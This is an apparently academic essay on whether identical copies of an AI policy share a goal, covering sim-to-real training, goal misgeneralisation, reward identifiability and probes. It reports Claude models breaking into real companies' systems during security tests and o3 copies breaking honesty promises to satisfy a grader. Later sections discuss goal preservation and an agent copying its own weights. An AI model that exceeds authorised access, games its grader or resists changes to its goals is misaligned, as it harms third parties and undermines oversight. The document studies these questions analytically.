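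A policy trained in a simulator can be very closely connected to a particular real place. For *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots*, Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2021) scanned two buildings, a furnished French castle and a modern office, and trained navigation policies in the scans. One policy, trained first on 72 other scanned scenes and then on the castle's scan, reached its destination in 10 of 11 trials in the real castle. It is natural to say this policy had learned its way around the castle, although it had trained only in scans. Another policy, trained only on the 72 other scenes, ran with the same weights in both real buildings and succeeded in all 11 trials in the castle but 5 of 10 in the office. That gap does not suggest that the policy had different goals in the two buildings.

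Real objects can also take part in selection, which matters more for teleosemantics than resemblance does. BayRn, a method described by He and Xu, adjusts the range of simulator settings according to how well the resulting policies do on a real robot. Every reward that shapes a policy's weights still comes from a virtual object, but success with real objects helps explain why the developers used those settings and therefore why the policy has those weights. A laboratory could also train thousands of policies, as Träuble and colleagues did, and keep whichever worked best on the robot. That would be selection by real success, even if no weights changed after the policies left the simulator.

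The designers' intentions give another reason to think the policy's goal concerns real blocks. If a system's functions come from what people design or use it for, the policy's function is to move real blocks, because nobody wanted the virtual ones moved for their own sake. On this view, every success in training was only practice, as it is for a trainee pilot in a flight simulator who wants to land aircraft and has not yet landed one. But the trainee knew what aircraft were before the lesson, whereas the policy had no prior knowledge of real blocks. This view also makes the goal depend on later decisions about how the policy is used. If the company uses a copy to control a character in a video game, that copy's function concerns virtual blocks, while the robot's still concerns wooden ones.

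### Anything that plays the part of a block

Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, describes Chalmers's test for when a virtual thing is also a real thing of the ordinary kind. A virtual calculator is a real calculator because it has the same organisation as a physical one and performs calculations. Perhaps the policy's goal likewise concerns anything with the right organisation, which for a block would mean responding correctly to pushes and looking right as it does so. The copies in the simulator and on the robot would then have the same goal, and both could achieve it.

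Juul objects that virtual reality and games always implement their source material selectively. A simulated block may have shape, mass, colour and friction, but no grain or chemistry, and it cannot burn. These omissions are a good reason to deny that it is a block in the full sense. They are less of a problem for the claim about the policy's goal, because the block's role for the policy can include only what the simulator implements.

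The objection does help with the two plants. Suppose developers had trained the sorting agent in a simulator where each fitting had a colour and a conductivity but no composition. Training could not have selected for copper, since no simulated fitting was made of it. Copper and the alloy would match the simulated fittings equally well, so the copies at Plant A and Plant B would have the same goal and both would succeed. There is a stronger case that an agent trained on real copper has a goal about copper, even if it ends up with the same weights.

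This answer needs a limit on what counts as playing the part. Träuble and colleagues also tested their policies with a sphere in place of the cube. If a policy pushes the sphere, one could say either that the sphere plays the part well enough or that the policy has mistaken it for a cube. If anything the policy pushes counts as playing the part, the policy can never be mistaken, which is the disjunction problem again.

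Someone who finds all this unconvincing may conclude that there is no fact about what the policy's goal is. Nothing in training distinguished virtual blocks from things that behave like blocks, and training is the only source of content for a robot finger's policy. That conclusion is reasonable for a simple policy trained in a generic simulator and, as in case 1, is compatible with saying that the copies share a goal. It is less convincing if real measurements or real tests shaped the training, or if the system can represent the difference between simulated and real things, as a language model can.

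### Whether randomisation widens the kind

Domain randomisation may seem to show that the robot's goal covers real wooden blocks as well as simulated ones. Jin and colleagues describe its aim as making real observations "a special case within the randomized synthetic distribution". If training determines the kind of thing a goal concerns, and reality is a special case of training, then real blocks should belong to that kind.

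The argument's premise about observations does not by itself support its conclusion about objects. In the formula, *x* stands for what the policy observes. A real camera may deliver an image that the simulator could also have produced, but the real table is not one of the settings *ξ*, which all produce virtual tables. Similarly, training the sorting agent on copper in many shades would prepare it for an alloy of any of those shades, even though the training included no alloy.

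Randomisation can rule out some of the kinds of object that a robot's goal might concern. If every block in training is red, the goal might concern red blocks or blocks in general. If the colour varies without affecting the reward, a preference for red no longer fits the rewards, which leaves broader kinds such as blocks in general. The same goes for friction, size and lighting. But however much developers vary these properties, every block in training is still virtual, so randomisation cannot rule out that the goal concerns only virtual blocks.

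Those respects may be few. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that automatic randomisation starts from calibrated real values and can adjust only the parameters that developers select. It also describes experiments in which mixing real demonstrations with simulated ones raised average success on six real tasks from 45% to 83%. Mixed training does vary whether the objects are virtual. If a policy does equally well by pushing a virtual block or a wooden one, a goal about virtual blocks alone no longer fits what it learned. A little real training may therefore do more than a lot of randomisation to make a policy's goal cover real objects.

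Experiments that compare the effects of different variations show where a policy is competent, not what its goal is. In more than 10,000 real trials, Jin and colleagues found that varying the table's height and the camera's position helped more than varying backgrounds or lighting. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best policy put a banana on a plate in 3 of 10 real trials when the simulated objects' positions varied within 10 cm, 5 of 10 at 20 cm and 4 of 10 at 30 cm. A robot that misses a banana on an unusually high table may still be trying to pick it up.

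Jin and colleagues also found that policies transferred better when the settings changed at every step rather than once per episode, so that the lighting and background might alter many times during a single movement. No real room changes like that, which makes it harder to think of randomisation as a way of including reality among the training worlds. They think the constant changes made the policies attend to the relevant objects and ignore the background. If so, a way of responding to objects carries over to the real table, which fits the view that the goal concerns whatever plays the part of a block.

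### A model that had already learned about giraffes

The case changes when the policy starts from a model trained on human text and images. Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained the company's Gemini model to control a four-legged robot that pushes a trolley to a target named in words. They first trained a smaller policy by reinforcement learning in simulated living rooms, giving it direct access to the simulator's data. Then they recorded hundreds of thousands of its successful episodes, with images and descriptions of the targets, and trained Gemini to imitate the actions, using only robot data from simulation.

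The researchers tested the result in a physical mock living room, with three targets at three levels of difficulty and ten trials of each. For comparison, they trained a smaller system on the same data. In a simulated replica of the room, Gemini's success rate was 53.0%, slightly below this baseline's 59.6%. On the real robot, Gemini did much better than the baseline in the hardest setting, where the target was behind the robot. The researchers also tried a toy giraffe 1.5 metres tall as the target, although the simulated objects had been mainly large furniture. Gemini pushed the trolley to the giraffe in seven of ten trials, and the baseline never did.

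Simulation cannot explain how the word "giraffe" came to guide the robot to that object. The connection must come from Gemini's earlier training, in which people had used the word for giraffes, and for pictures and toys of them. If language models inherit reference from the people who wrote their training data, as Koch argues, the robot's target was a real object, rather than a virtual giraffe or something that played the part of one. Putnam's argument about brains that have spent their whole existence in a vat has little force here, because Gemini had been trained on human uses of words before it entered the simulator. It saw virtual sofas there under the description "sofa", but the word already had a long history.

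Other parts of the goal may have a different source. The instruction named the target, and the robot's habit of pushing the trolley came from the simulated episodes. Gemini had presumably seen trolleys in photographs, so its state for the trolley may be about real trolleys, but this depends on whether the new skill uses what Gemini learned earlier. A single goal, "the trolley is at the giraffe", could get part of its content from human language and part from a simulator.

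The baseline also used image and text networks that had learned from human data, and it followed instructions in Italian after training only on English ones, so the experiment doesn't show that it was an isolated brain in a vat. The experiment compares two systems with different pretraining, which probably also differ in how well they kept their earlier knowledge while learning to move. He and Xu report that training on actions can erode a model's grasp of language and images. *MolmoB0T* kept its model's vision network frozen during training, partly to prevent this. Such erosion would weaken the argument from language, because the word "giraffe" might lose its connection to what steers the robot.

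### Models that took the real world for a simulation

In 2026 several AI models made the opposite mistake. In September, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Each test gave the model an invented scenario and a secret to retrieve from a target machine. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet accessible.

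The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. When researchers showed the evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, those copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly done so only about 1% of the time. Copies with the same weights therefore reached opposite judgements in different contexts. Another model, used internally at Anthropic, investigated whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and stopped much later when it recognised a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 found a company with almost the same name as the invented one. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.

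Anthropic found no sign that Opus 4.7 had goals beyond its assigned task, but that leaves open what the task was about. The exercise's designers used the target's name for something they had invented, and the secret existed only on their machine. If their instructions determined what the model's goal was about, breaking into the real company could not achieve it. In that case, Opus 4.7 was wrong about where its target was, much as the copy at Plant B is wrong about the metal in its bin if its goal is copper.

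Alternatively, the goal may have concerned anything that could serve as the target, real or simulated. When Mythos 5 saw signs that its surroundings were real, it sometimes noted that its next step would work in either case. The researchers replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to a harmful plan and added evidence that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged that they might be real in 88% of replays, compared with about 11% without the added evidence, but it went on acting outside the exercise about as often as before. If its goal had been limited to simulated systems, the added evidence would probably have changed its behaviour more.

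Other replays suggest a narrower goal. When an unambiguous message told Mythos 5 that it was on the live internet, it always abandoned its original route, and in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. When the internal model was shown only clear evidence that the systems were real, it never engaged them and always looked for simulated targets instead. Opus 4.7 responded more to prohibitions than to evidence that the company was real. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unaltered replays and about 67% when the researchers added evidence that the company was real. This fell to 23% when a notice on the company's system said that access was not permitted, and to zero when a direct instruction prohibited it.

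The most plausible reading is that the models were after the exercise's secret and were too ready to treat whatever they could reach as part of the exercise. Their goal did not require the target to be simulated, since Opus 4.7 pursued it on a system it knew was real. Developers want a robot's goal to carry over to real objects in this way, because a policy whose goal required virtual blocks might stop working on a real table. But the security tests were safe only if the models' actions stayed inside the simulation, and a goal that applies to whatever serves as the target would not keep them there.

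This reading depends on what the models believed, and the evidence about that is weak. In July Anthropic said that the models had attacked real systems, apparently because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. Mythos 5 more readily admitted possible harm when told its answer would stay private, and tools for reading its internal activity showed weak signs of doubts it had not expressed. If it suspected the systems were real, its persistence is evidence that it had a broader goal, or that it had a narrow goal and cared little about the harm it might cause in pursuing it.

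## Testing whether two copies pursue the same goal

Anthropic replayed the security incidents, changing what a model saw and recording what it did next. An engineer could compare the copies at Plant A and Plant B in the same way, but the test would miss any difference purely in the wide content of their goals, because strict duplicates that get the same readings make the same movements, however long the test runs.

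A test can still narrow down what goal the shared policy pursues. A result for one copy also holds for the others, so the engineer can test a third copy in a laboratory without stopping work at either plant.

### Telling each copy about itself

Identical copies can start to act differently once they receive different information. Suppose two copies of an LLM agent each receive a true message about the metal at their plant. The copy at Plant A reads that its fittings are copper and carries on, while the copy at Plant B reads that its fittings are an alloy, stops, and asks for a new delivery.

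If the engineer had swapped the two messages, the copy at Plant A would have stopped and the copy at Plant B would have carried on. Both copies are therefore disposed to stop when told that the fittings aren't copper. This is fairly good evidence that both are pursuing copper, and no evidence that their goals differ.

Information about the agents' past works the same way. In case 2, one agent trained on copper and the other on the alloy, and they ended up with the same weights. Suppose an engineer tells each agent which metal it trained on and offers it a labelled tray of each. If each takes the metal from its own training, an externalist may conclude that their goals differed all along. An internalist will answer that both follow one rule, "take the metal I trained on", and that the messages told them which metal that was. Both descriptions predict the same choices, even if the engineer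 swaps the messages.

### Paying for an assay

Telling copper apart from copper-like readings requires a situation in which the two goals call for different actions and the agent can find out which metal it has. Suppose a store holds 1,000 fittings, half of them copper and half alloy, and the bin takes 500. The agent knows the proportions but can't tell the metals apart with its own sensors. It can use an assay machine, which is accurate but slow. In one shift it can follow either of two routines:

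| Routine | Fittings in the bin | Copper fittings in the bin |
|---|---|---|
| No assay | 500 | 250 on average |
| Assay, and keep only copper | 400 | 400 |

An agent that wants copper will assay, because 400 is better than 250. An agent that wants copper-like readings won't, because every fitting in the store gives those readings and 500 is better than 400.

If a share *p* of the store is copper, the agent gets 500*p* copper fittings without the machine, so an agent that wants copper should assay only if *p* is below 0.8. In training *p* was 1, so an agent that wanted copper would have ignored the machine even if it had been there, just as an agent that wanted the readings would.

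By varying *p*, an engineer can also measure a mixture of the two goals. Suppose the agent values an alloy fitting at some fraction *v* of a copper one. Without the machine, its bin is worth 500(*p* + (1 − *p*)*v*), and with the machine 400. These are equal when

*v* = (0.8 − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

If the agent assays while copper makes up less than 70% of the store and stops above that, *v* is 0.1/0.3, or one third. The formula applies only when *p* is at least 0.4, because below that the store holds fewer than 400 copper fittings.

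Neither choice is conclusive by itself. An agent that wants copper won't assay if it believes the whole store is copper, or if it never learned what the machine does. The original sorting agent, with its camera, probe and fixed weights, would probably ignore the machine because it never learned what the machine does, so the test suits only a more capable agent. Another agent might assay out of habit because its training rewarded using instruments. The engineer can check for this by telling the agent that everything in the store is copper. It should then stop assaying if it was doing so to get copper, but it may continue if it was acting out of habit.

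If the shared policy passes these checks, it is hard to argue that the copies only ever wanted certain readings. But the test doesn't refute the view that a copy's present surroundings determine what its goal is about. Someone who holds that view can say that the copy from Plant B wanted the alloy until it came to the store, where new information changed its goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

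The best-known experiments that distinguish between two candidate goals used simple video games. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, where a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned a reward. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't memorise a route, but in training the coin was always at the far right, against a wall.

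The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. It differs from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

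The agent's goal could also have been to reach the wall, rather than the right-hand end. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept going right. They also looked at the critic, a part of the system that learns to estimate future reward and helps to train the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. So two parts of the same trained system had learned different substitutes for the coin.

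Other games gave similar results. Agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in mazes then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had left open whether the colour or the shape mattered, so this was a mistake only if the designers cared about the shape. Another game rewarded opening chests and had twice as many chests as keys during training. The agent learned to collect keys, and it kept collecting them when there were twice as many keys as chests, even though half the keys were useless.

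These experiments show that comparing copies by what they achieve can be misleading. Suppose one copy of the CoinRun agent plays the training levels and another plays levels with a randomly placed coin. Both run to the right, but the first gets the coin every time and the second usually misses it, so an observer might wrongly conclude that only the first wants coins. Conversely, two agents that both collect the coin in every training level may behave differently elsewhere. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the resulting agents were far more likely to go for it wherever it was.

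The CoinRun agents were small networks, and later work examines what causes such errors and how to prevent them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training objectives. Domain randomisation usually aims for a high average reward over many levels. The alternative minimises the worst expected regret, where regret is the gap between the reward a policy receives and the most it could have received. If the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand and the agent always misses it there, its average reward falls only from 10 to 9.99, but its regret on that level is 10. In grid-world experiments, domain randomisation produced goal misgeneralisation, while regret-based methods were more robust but didn't always find the ideal policy.

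*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies whether an agent's behaviour in new environments can be predicted from how it was trained. It covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an LLM agent in a grid world always fetched a key, unlocked a door and reached the goal, but objects that looked like goals and earned nothing also influenced its movements. The paper conjectures that associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games, compete with the task in the prompt.

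*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may result in goal misgeneralisation. It discusses this result alongside an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent must learn what causes what in an environment to be robustly capable there. Competence therefore constrains an agent's beliefs about the world much more than it constrains the agent's goal.

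### Why many rewards fit one policy

In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers try to work out from an agent's behaviour what reward it is maximising. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two obstacles. The first, which they regard as largely superficial, concerns how to write the reward down. As with utilities, changing the scale doesn't affect what the agent does, and a reward that is the same everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. The more serious obstacle is that two different goals may produce the same behaviour in the agent's present environment but different behaviour in another.

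Even with a single environment and complete knowledge of the policy, the range of possible rewards is wide. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that one can take any reward *R*₁ and replace it with

*R*₂(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*₁(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

without changing which policies are best. Here *s* is the present state, *a* the action, *s*′ the next state and *γ* the discount on later rewards. Φ, the shaping potential, can assign any number to each state. Along any path, the Φ that one step adds cancels the Φ that the next step subtracts. Only the value for the starting state is left, and the agent can do nothing about that.

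For example, let the sorting agent's *γ* be 0.9, and let Φ be 1 while the agent holds a fitting and 0 otherwise.

| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Grip a fitting | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Drop it in the bin | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Drop it on the floor | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

Gripping a fitting and then binning it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original reward and 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.9 under the shaped one. The agent would behave the same under either reward, but someone who saw only the right-hand column might think that its goal was to grip fittings and that it cared about the bin only to avoid the floor.

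*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) calculates exactly how much of an agent's reward is left undetermined by its policy. It assumes an agent that takes every action some of the time and better actions more often. If there are *n* states and *k* actions, a reward consists of *nk* numbers, but observing the policy fixes only *n*(*k* − 1) of them. With 100 states and four actions, that leaves 100 of the 400 numbers free. The policy doesn't determine how good each state is for the agent in the long run, and each choice of those values gives exactly one reward that fits the policy.

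A second environment can remove this freedom. Suppose the gripper is greasy, so every fitting slips back onto the belt. An agent whose shaped reward gives 0.9 for each grip, whatever follows, will keep gripping. An agent with the original reward gets nothing for gripping and will switch to any other task that earns reward. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two agents have the same reward but face sufficiently different environments, or discount the future differently, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this fails when one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the reward into the same new reward. The old and new rewards then produce the same policies in both environments.

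The result holds only if the reward can't depend on the next state. If it can, as in the formula from Ng and colleagues, the shaped reward for a grip that slips is 0, and the greasy gripper no longer distinguishes the two.

Amin and Singh let the experimenter choose the environments. In one of their mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value a square *y* on the way. The experimenter moves the walls and finds that the agent settles for *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4. This shows that the agent also values *y*, and roughly how much.

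An experimenter with complete control over where actions lead needs few experiments. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent direct choices between pairs. In each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. About 21 experiments would be enough for 100 states and a precision of one hundredth. The store with an adjustable share of copper works on the same principle, since an agent that skips the assay is gambling on each fitting.

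Two assumptions limit what we can learn from this about the plants. Cao and colleagues assume that both agents have the same reward, which is what we want to test. Their theorem does allow for no single reward fitting both agents, which would be evidence against a shared goal (or against the assumption that both agents choose well). Amin and Singh assume a fixed list of states, so someone must first decide whether "copper in the bin" and "alloy in the bin" are one state or two. If they are one, they must have the same reward. If they are two but the agent can't perceive the difference, we can't infer from its behaviour how it values each.

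### Predicting a copy in a new place

It may be possible to predict what a copy will do in other environments without identifying its goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how far this is possible in favourable conditions. The agent in the paper chooses whatever is best according to its internal model of causes and effects. This model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the environment where people have observed the agent. The observer knows what the agent values but not the rest of the model.

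Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the observed population, 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. Among them, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who all take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level. The observer can't rule out either choice, because nobody has seen how well the treatments work for the other 60% once the drug changes their blood pressure, and the AI's model could predict any success rate for them. The 40% give treatment 1 a lead of 0.2 (0.4 − 0.2), and the other 60% could add or subtract as much as 0.6. The AI could therefore estimate the advantage of treatment 1 as anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8.

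The more often the new condition occurred in the original environment, the narrower the range. In training, the sorting agent never encountered a fitting that had copper's readings but a different composition. As the probability of a condition falls to zero, the range grows to its full width, from −1 to 1, so the observer can't infer anything from the agent's training behaviour about what it would choose once it knew it was handling alloy. Bellot and colleagues also show that if the AI learns only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision. The range narrows when the observer sees the agent in several environments and widens when the observer is uncertain about its goal. If the AI pursues some unknown substitute for the intended goal, the observer can't guarantee anything from its behaviour without being able to say how closely that substitute is related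 to the intended goal.

This is less of a problem for comparing copies than for predicting their behavior, because two copies with the same weights and memory have the same internal model, whatever it is. To find out how the copy at Plant B would respond to a new situation, a tester can put a duplicate in that situation and watch. That won't help if the situation is dangerous, or if the laboratory leaves out a detail that changes the agent's choice.

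### Looking for the goal inside

When behaviour doesn't settle whether two copies have the same goal, researchers can examine the computation inside them. The usual tool is a probe, a small program that learns to read some fact from a network's activations. Researchers collect activations in many situations, label each situation, and train the probe to predict the labels from the activations.

A probe's labels come from outside the network. Suppose an engineer trains a probe on the sorting agent's activations at Plant A, using the plant's stock list to label fittings "copper" or "steel". The probe learns to label a certain pattern "copper". If the engineer attaches it to the copy at Plant B, it will still label that pattern "copper", even though the fittings that produce the pattern there are alloy. A colleague who trained a probe at Plant B would find the same pattern and call it "alloy".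 Each probe is accurate where it was trained, but an engineer can't tell which label is right by inspecting the pattern alone. This is why Chalmers suggested giving a thought-logging system facts about the environment.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They conclude that an agent's internals need not completely encode its goal. They also criticise measures based on behaviour, such as one from MacDermott and colleagues, which counts a decision as directed at a goal to the extent that the goal predicts it. A mouse that runs to the cheese could be after that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. One can always add more detail to the description of the goal, and no general rule determines where to stop.

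That objection is sound, but tests are still useful. A test such as the assay can settle whether a policy responds to composition, and another could settle whether it prefers new fittings to old ones. But no finite series of tests can exclude every finer description of the policy's goal that has yet to make a difference to its behavior.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. With enough data, the classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The experiment is limited because it used raw weights, whereas most probes use activations, and the classifier may have been the wrong kind. Even if many sets of weights can serve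 the same goal, identical copies share one set, so a probe that works on one copy will work on the other and give the same reading. The probe can confirm that two copies have the same internal goal state, but not that their goals have the same satisfaction condition.

Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's use of probes on a larger model, Claude Fable 5, which found that the model represents training environments that are easy to cheat in differently from those that are hard to cheat in. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader (the process that scores its outputs) changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is better evidence than a probe alone because it shows that the representation affects what the model does. But the researchers still had to know from other sources which environments were easy to cheat in and what the grader was.

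### Copies that think someone is grading them

Two copies of a model may act quite differently because one believes it is being graded and the other doesn't. A single goal with a condition in it can produce both behaviours, so the difference alone doesn't show that the copies have different goals.

Suppose the sorting agent wants copper in the bin if an inspector is going to check it, and otherwise just wants a full bin. It has to choose its routine before it knows whether there will be an inspection. If it thinks the probability of an inspection is *q*, skipping the assay is worth 250*q* + 500(1 − *q*), or 500 − 250*q*, and assaying is worth 400. It should assay if *q* is above 0.4. A copy at a plant where it expects inspections nine times in ten will assay (400 against 275), and a copy where it expects them one time in ten won't (475 against 400). The two copies have the same goal, and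 each would use the other's routine if it had the other's beliefs about inspections.

Højmark and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to test whether a model pursues a grader's approval. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task, while company leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

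With a late checkpoint, or saved version, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. With an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Both copies were probably influenced by what they thought the grader would reward, and more strongly after more training, so the results don't show that one late copy wanted to deceive and the other wanted to be honest.

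The documents name two authorities because naming only one gave misleading results. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law favoured a certain coding style. It concluded that the leaders must support the law, and adopted the style. A model has no reason to make this inference when the documents say that the two authorities disagree. The researchers tried the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leaders. On short coding tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

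However, fine-tuning changes the weights, so the two copies are no longer identical, and the method is valid only if the documents changed the copies' beliefs but not their goals. There is some reason to doubt this, because both sets of documents made the earlier checkpoint break promises less often, possibly by drawing attention to honesty. But the difference between the two copies of the later checkpoint is probably too large for this effect to explain.

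Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some contexts and not in others. A model could aim to satisfy the user in ordinary chat and the grader in tasks that resemble its training. One can always describe this as a single goal by joining the two with an "if". In symbols, let *g* be 1 when the model believes it is being graded and 0 otherwise. Any two rewards *R*₁ and *R*₂ then combine into one:

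*R*(*s*, *g*) = *gR*₁(*s*) + (1 − *g*)*R*₂(*s*)

Since this works for any pair of goals, the description is empty unless it predicts something that two separate habits would not.

One such prediction is that the sorting agent will give something up to learn whether an inspection is coming. If it thinks the chance of an inspection is 50%, its best choice is to assay, which is worth 400. If it could find out in advance, it would assay only when an inspector was coming, for an average of (400 + 500)/2 = 450. It should therefore be willing to give up as many as 50 fittings to see the inspector's schedule. An agent that merely has a habit of assaying whenever it sees a clipboard would give up nothing. If an agent gives up fittings to see the schedule and changes its routine when the schedule changes, that is evidence that one conditional goal leads it both to assay and to skip the assay.

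The test doesn't show why the agent cares about inspections. The agent might want the inspector's approval for its own sake, or it might want only a full bin and expect the plant to replace an agent that fails a check. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure doesn't separate these two motives either, because both lead a model to do what it thinks its overseers reward.

A capable agent may also recognise the test. When a prompt stated that the grader wanted one coding style and users wanted another, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. An LLM agent in the store could guess that the assay machine was put there to test whether it cares about copper, and use the machine only for that reason.

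## What each answer implies for keeping goals stable

An engineer who has tested an agent in a laboratory will want the result to hold for copies at other sites and in later months. As a simple safeguard, the engineer can check that nobody has altered the weights by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from the weights files. If the checksums from Plant A and Plant B match, the files are almost certainly identical. Whether a match also shows that the copies still have the goal the engineer tested depends on what determines a goal.

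If a copy's present surroundings fix its goal, the goal can change while every weight stays the same, so the checksum can't show that the goal is stable. The goal might change when the operators connect the copy to the arm at Plant B, or gradually, through slow switching. If functions come from people's intentions, it might change when the manager decides to use the copy for the alloy. An engineer who holds this view has to check deliveries and work orders as well as files, and repeat the checks whenever any of these change.

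If training history fixes the goal, a match is much more informative. It shows that the copy has the weights that training on copper produced, so it still has the same goal at Plant B. But the copy now fails at that goal without detecting the failure. Its readings are normal, its bin fills up and its log records a success, so the engineer needs to check the metal itself.

If internal state fixes the goal, the goal stays the same as long as the copy's weights and memory do, but what satisfies it changes from copper to the alloy. A certificate that the copy wants "fittings around here that give these readings" would be accurate at both plants, but a customer couldn't learn from it which metal to expect.

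There is also a reason to distrust the checksum that doesn't depend on any theory of content. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed system's behaviour as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the weights, *S* is the scaffolding around them, such as prompts, memory and tools, and *C* is the context of use. In the paper's example, two medical systems use the same weights. One answers a question about a drug interaction immediately. The other, following its instructions, first asks about the patient's history, medication and allergies. No test of the weights alone can tell the two systems apart. Testing the scaffolding alone wouldn't work either, because the same scaffolding can affect models differently. In a trial with three models, a prompt meant to help users check answers raised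 one model's score to the maximum and had no effect on another's.

### An agent that wants to keep its goals

The agent may have its own reason to keep its goals stable. Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their utility functions unless something counteracts that tendency. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of a book-loving agent that would work against everything it had valued if an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning books. The talk allows for a few exceptions, such as an agent that comes to value revenge so that others will believe its threats.

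Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them, although it will readily revise the subgoals that serve them. He calls this goal-content integrity. He adds that software agents can copy themselves exactly, so the survival of any particular machine may matter little to them. It may be better to think of such agents as "teleological threads", which continue as long as their final values do.

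The theories of content give different numbers of threads for the two plants. If training history determines goals, all copies from one training run belong to a single thread. If present surroundings determine them, the thread splits when a copy becomes established at Plant B.

Bostrom argues that agents have a reason to preserve their goals, but this does not mean they will. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher Gallow found that randomly selected desires merely bias an agent towards certain choices, including keeping its desires. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals as a whole. The same could be true of preserving a goal.

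Suppose a language-model version of the sorting agent at Plant A wants copper in the bins at both plants and can send its weights to Plant B. Copying the weights is not enough. Depending on which of the three answers is right, the copy will want copper but be unable to recognise it, come to want the alloy, or have a goal that the alloy satisfies. In each case it will fill the bin with what the sender considers the wrong metal, so the sender also needs to supply a way to tell copper from the alloy.

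Whether a test is worth sending depends on how likely Plant B is to stock the alloy. Suppose the copy can bin 500 fittings in a shift, or 450 if it checks their density. If it finds alloy, it orders copper and still bins 250 copper fittings. Let *q* be the probability that Plant B stocks the alloy. The sender can expect 500(1 − *q*) copper fittings without the test and 450(1 − *q*) + 250*q* with it, so the test is worth sending if *q* is more than one in six. If *q* is 30%, the test raises the expected number from 350 to 390.

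If words take their content from present surroundings, the message "collect copper" could become an instruction to collect the alloy once the copy had settled at Plant B. Sending a sample of copper, or an instruction to accept only fittings with a density of about 8.96 grams per cubic centimetre, would be safer. The sender would also have to pass on its prompt or notes if its wish for copper came from them rather than from its training.

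Omohundro expects an agent that foresees changes to itself to make its present goals explicit, because its designers may have left them implicit in an algorithm. This could be difficult for the sorting agent. Its training may never have settled whether the goal was copper or copper-like fittings, so writing the goal down could mean choosing between them for the first time.

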